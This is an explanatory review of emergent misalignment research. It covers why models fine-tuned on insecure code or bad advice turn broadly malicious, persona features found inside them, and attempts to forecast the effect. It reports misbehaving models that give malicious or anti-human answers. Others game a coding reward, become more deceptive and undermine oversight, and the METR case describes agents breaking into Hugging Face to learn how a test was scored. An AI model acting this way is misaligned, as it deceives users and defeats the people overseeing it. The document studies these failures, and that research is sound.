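A model trained on insecure code could fit its training examples either by learning only to write insecure code or by learning to be malicious in general. The most common explanation for why it learns the broader behavior is based on what it had already learned from text. Web text contains many villains, and a person who secretly puts flaws into a customer's software is likely to be dishonest in other ways. A model that has learned to predict such text already has something like a general trait for malicious characters. Strengthening that trait makes insecure code more probable, and it may take a smaller change than learning a new rule that applies only to code.

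A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the assistant being malicious, and 1 in a million to it being helpful except that it secretly writes insecure code. The remaining probability goes to the assistant being simply helpful. A simply helpful assistant writes insecure code by accident 5% of the time, and the other two kinds always write it.

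Each example then multiplies the odds of the malicious assistant over the helpful one by 20, so after three examples the malicious assistant is about 8 times as probable. It is also 1,000 times as probable as the assistant with the narrow flaw, and further examples will not change that, because both would write the same code. If the user asked for insecure code for a class, all three assistants would write it, so the examples would leave the original probabilities unchanged. This matches the result of the educational control. Actual training is much less tidy than this calculation, since 500 examples had little effect and the fine-tuned GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most questions.

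The preference for rules with few features could not help in CoinRun, and here it favors the wrong rule. How simple a rule is depends on which features the model already has. "Malicious" is one feature, while "helpful except when writing code" combines at least two.

Nadaf calls this the inference account, because the model treats the examples as evidence about who wrote them. In 2026, Anthropic researchers Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah proposed a related account, the persona selection model, in which training selects among characters the model learned from text. Nadaf calls the alternative the accumulation account, in which training adjusts whatever parameters help with the narrow task, and some of those parameters also affect unrelated behavior. Broad misalignment would then be a side effect of shared parameters, with no general trait involved.

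Several results support the claim that the broad solution is easier to learn. Soligo and colleagues showed this in 2026, according to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning rate schedule. They found no strong run that fit the training data as well and behaved better on other topics. This is weaker evidence, because they may not have searched in the right way.

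Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is only one number per answer and carries far less information than 6,000 written examples. This is easier to explain if the model already had a general trait that the reward could strengthen. Some of the trained models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

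The explanation should also work for traits that aren't malicious. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites a late 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless but distinctive data, such as an outdated classification of birds, and found unexpected changes in the identity the models took on. Most people who used outdated bird names wrote long ago, so the names are evidence about the author, just as insecure code is. The accumulation account doesn't predict a coherent change of identity from bird names, although it doesn't rule one out.

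### Finding the trait inside the model

If fine-tuning strengthens an existing trait, researchers should be able to find the trait in the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activity at each moment as a combination of a few features from a long list. Theirs learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activity on text like its original training data, before any fine-tuning on bad advice.

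They compared the activity of the original and the fine-tuned models on the same questions and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then tested these features by steering, which means adding a feature's pattern to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

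In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activity had fallen most. One was most active where an assistant's reply begins. Restoring it reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model, and incoherent answers stayed below 1%. Removing such features from the original model often did little to make it malicious. Bad-advice training therefore seems to both strengthen a bad character and weaken the usual helpful one.

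Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made up to 62% of a model's answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for those most closely tied to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the trait comes from ordinary text.

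Nadaf looked for the trait without using a misaligned model. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same reply twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. Since the reply was the same, the difference in the model's activity should reflect who is speaking. He did this in four unrelated fields, including code and sports, and found a few directions of activity that the four shared far more than expected by chance.

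Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The experiment shows that the bad behavior depended on directions that already existed, which supports the inference account. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn the task without the broad trait. It also covers only one model.

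### Nearness to the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions that more closely resembled their training data. They collected 822 real user questions that could receive a malicious answer and measured each question's distance from the average training example, using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. They argue that emergent misalignment therefore doesn't come from a single malicious character, which should act badly on every topic.

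These correlations are partly a product of the method. Li and colleagues averaged the questions in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise, and reported results from the best-performing layer of each network, though many other layers showed the same trend. In three of the four datasets, all but insecure code, open-ended questions were also closer to the training data, and such questions leave more room for a bad answer.

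The format of the training data also mattered. When bad medical advice was rewritten as code comments and functions, or insecure code as a conversation about code, the code versions always produced less misalignment, by 52.5% on average. This may be why insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice in the OpenAI experiments and in the Imperial College London work that Quanta Magazine (2025) describes.

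They also tested whether a single direction of activity accounts for misalignment in different models. In versions of one model trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, the directions were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical). The medical direction was almost unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the medical model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. This is strong evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply strengthens one universal trait. Wang and colleagues found sarcastic and toxic features in different amounts after different kinds of bad advice, which supports the same conclusion.

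The evidence against characters in general is weaker. Li and colleagues told four models to act evil and found almost no correlation, on average, between distance and bad answers. But the individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and for one model the correlation was as strong as it was after fine-tuning. A model could also learn a malicious character that it plays mainly in conversations like those it trained on, and the trigger experiment shows that fine-tuning can tie misalignment to a condition.

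Most likely, both accounts are partly right, and fine-tuning strengthens traits that the model learned from text, with the largest change on inputs similar to the new training data. A repair can therefore look more complete than it is. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all measured misalignment from a model with about 120 examples of secure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless examples passed the standard test and still misbehaved on some questions when the instructions resembled its coding data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that an apparently instant recovery was largely due to differences in the length of training answers. When the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

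### Did anyone predict it?

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The Decoder reports that they rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the statements against humans. Surprise ratings are not probability forecasts. Still, the idea that a model learns characters from text, which now seems an obvious explanation, did not lead these researchers to expect the result.

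An explanation that arrives after a result can easily be fitted to it. The educational control came with the original discovery, so it helped shape the explanation and can't count as a test of it. Later experiments are better tests. The explanation implied that bad advice in other fields should have the same effect, that good advice should not, and that harmless data could also change a model's apparent identity. All three turned out to be true. But the explanation did not predict how strong the effect would be. The measured rates range from a few percent to over 40%, depending on the format of the data, the model and the questions.

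Researchers have tried to make more precise forecasts from models' internal features. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misaligned answers appeared only when about 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%, when behavior tests still found no misalignment. The feature was also more active in a model that learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

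These are useful early warnings, but not complete forecasts. At 5% bad data the model passed the behavior tests, so someone who stopped there and treated the feature as a yes-or-no signal might have called it a false alarm. The feature measures how far training has pushed a model in a bad direction, but researchers still need to know how far is too far. They also chose the feature because it stood out in models they already knew were misaligned. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by ranking features only by how much they changed on the training data, without any misalignment test. The toxic persona and three sarcastic ones still appeared among the top 100, but someone would have had to read all 100 and recognize which were dangerous.

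Nadaf forecast misalignment by measuring how much the first step of training would shift a model from good answers toward bad ones on each test question. These estimates correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the shifts he later measured, up to 375 steps into training. But they mostly identified questions on which the model's answers were easy to change, whichever dataset it trained on. A first step on ordinary, harmless conversations moved the model toward bad answers even more than a first step on insecure code. So the method can help predict which questions will show misalignment, but not yet whether a dataset will cause it.

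Zhang and colleagues also predicted alignment scores for individual questions from a model's activity before fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues reworded questions or added random characters, their distance measure stopped working, and they had to fit a new direction to the answers of a model that had already gone through the harmful training. That direction then predicted changes with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. It is useful for understanding a misaligned model, but it can't help a developer decide whether to start training, because finding it requires a model that has already been trained.

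*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The toxic persona feature has more than one possible reading, like the internal state that might mean "dog" or "dog or horse in poor light", because the bad models it distinguishes from good ones had also all learned to give wrong answers. The paper also cites a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers found in chat data and that failed to work on ordinary web text.

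Most of these experiments use training data that are unrealistically uniform. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites the criticism that developers would normally mix such data with much harmless material, and Wang and colleagues found that some natural human data caused misalignment only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents which broke into the company Hugging Face during a hacking test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Training that rewards high scores could plausibly produce this habit, so the question of which goals training instills already applies to real systems, although METR's report does not establish the habit's cause.

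To test these forecasting methods properly, researchers would start with a dataset that nobody has trained on. They would publish the expected rate of misaligned answers and the questions most likely to produce them, then train a model and compare its answers with the forecast. They could also train several models on the educational version of the insecure code, since the inference account predicts that it will cause little misalignment and Nadaf's results suggest that this prediction may fail in smaller models.
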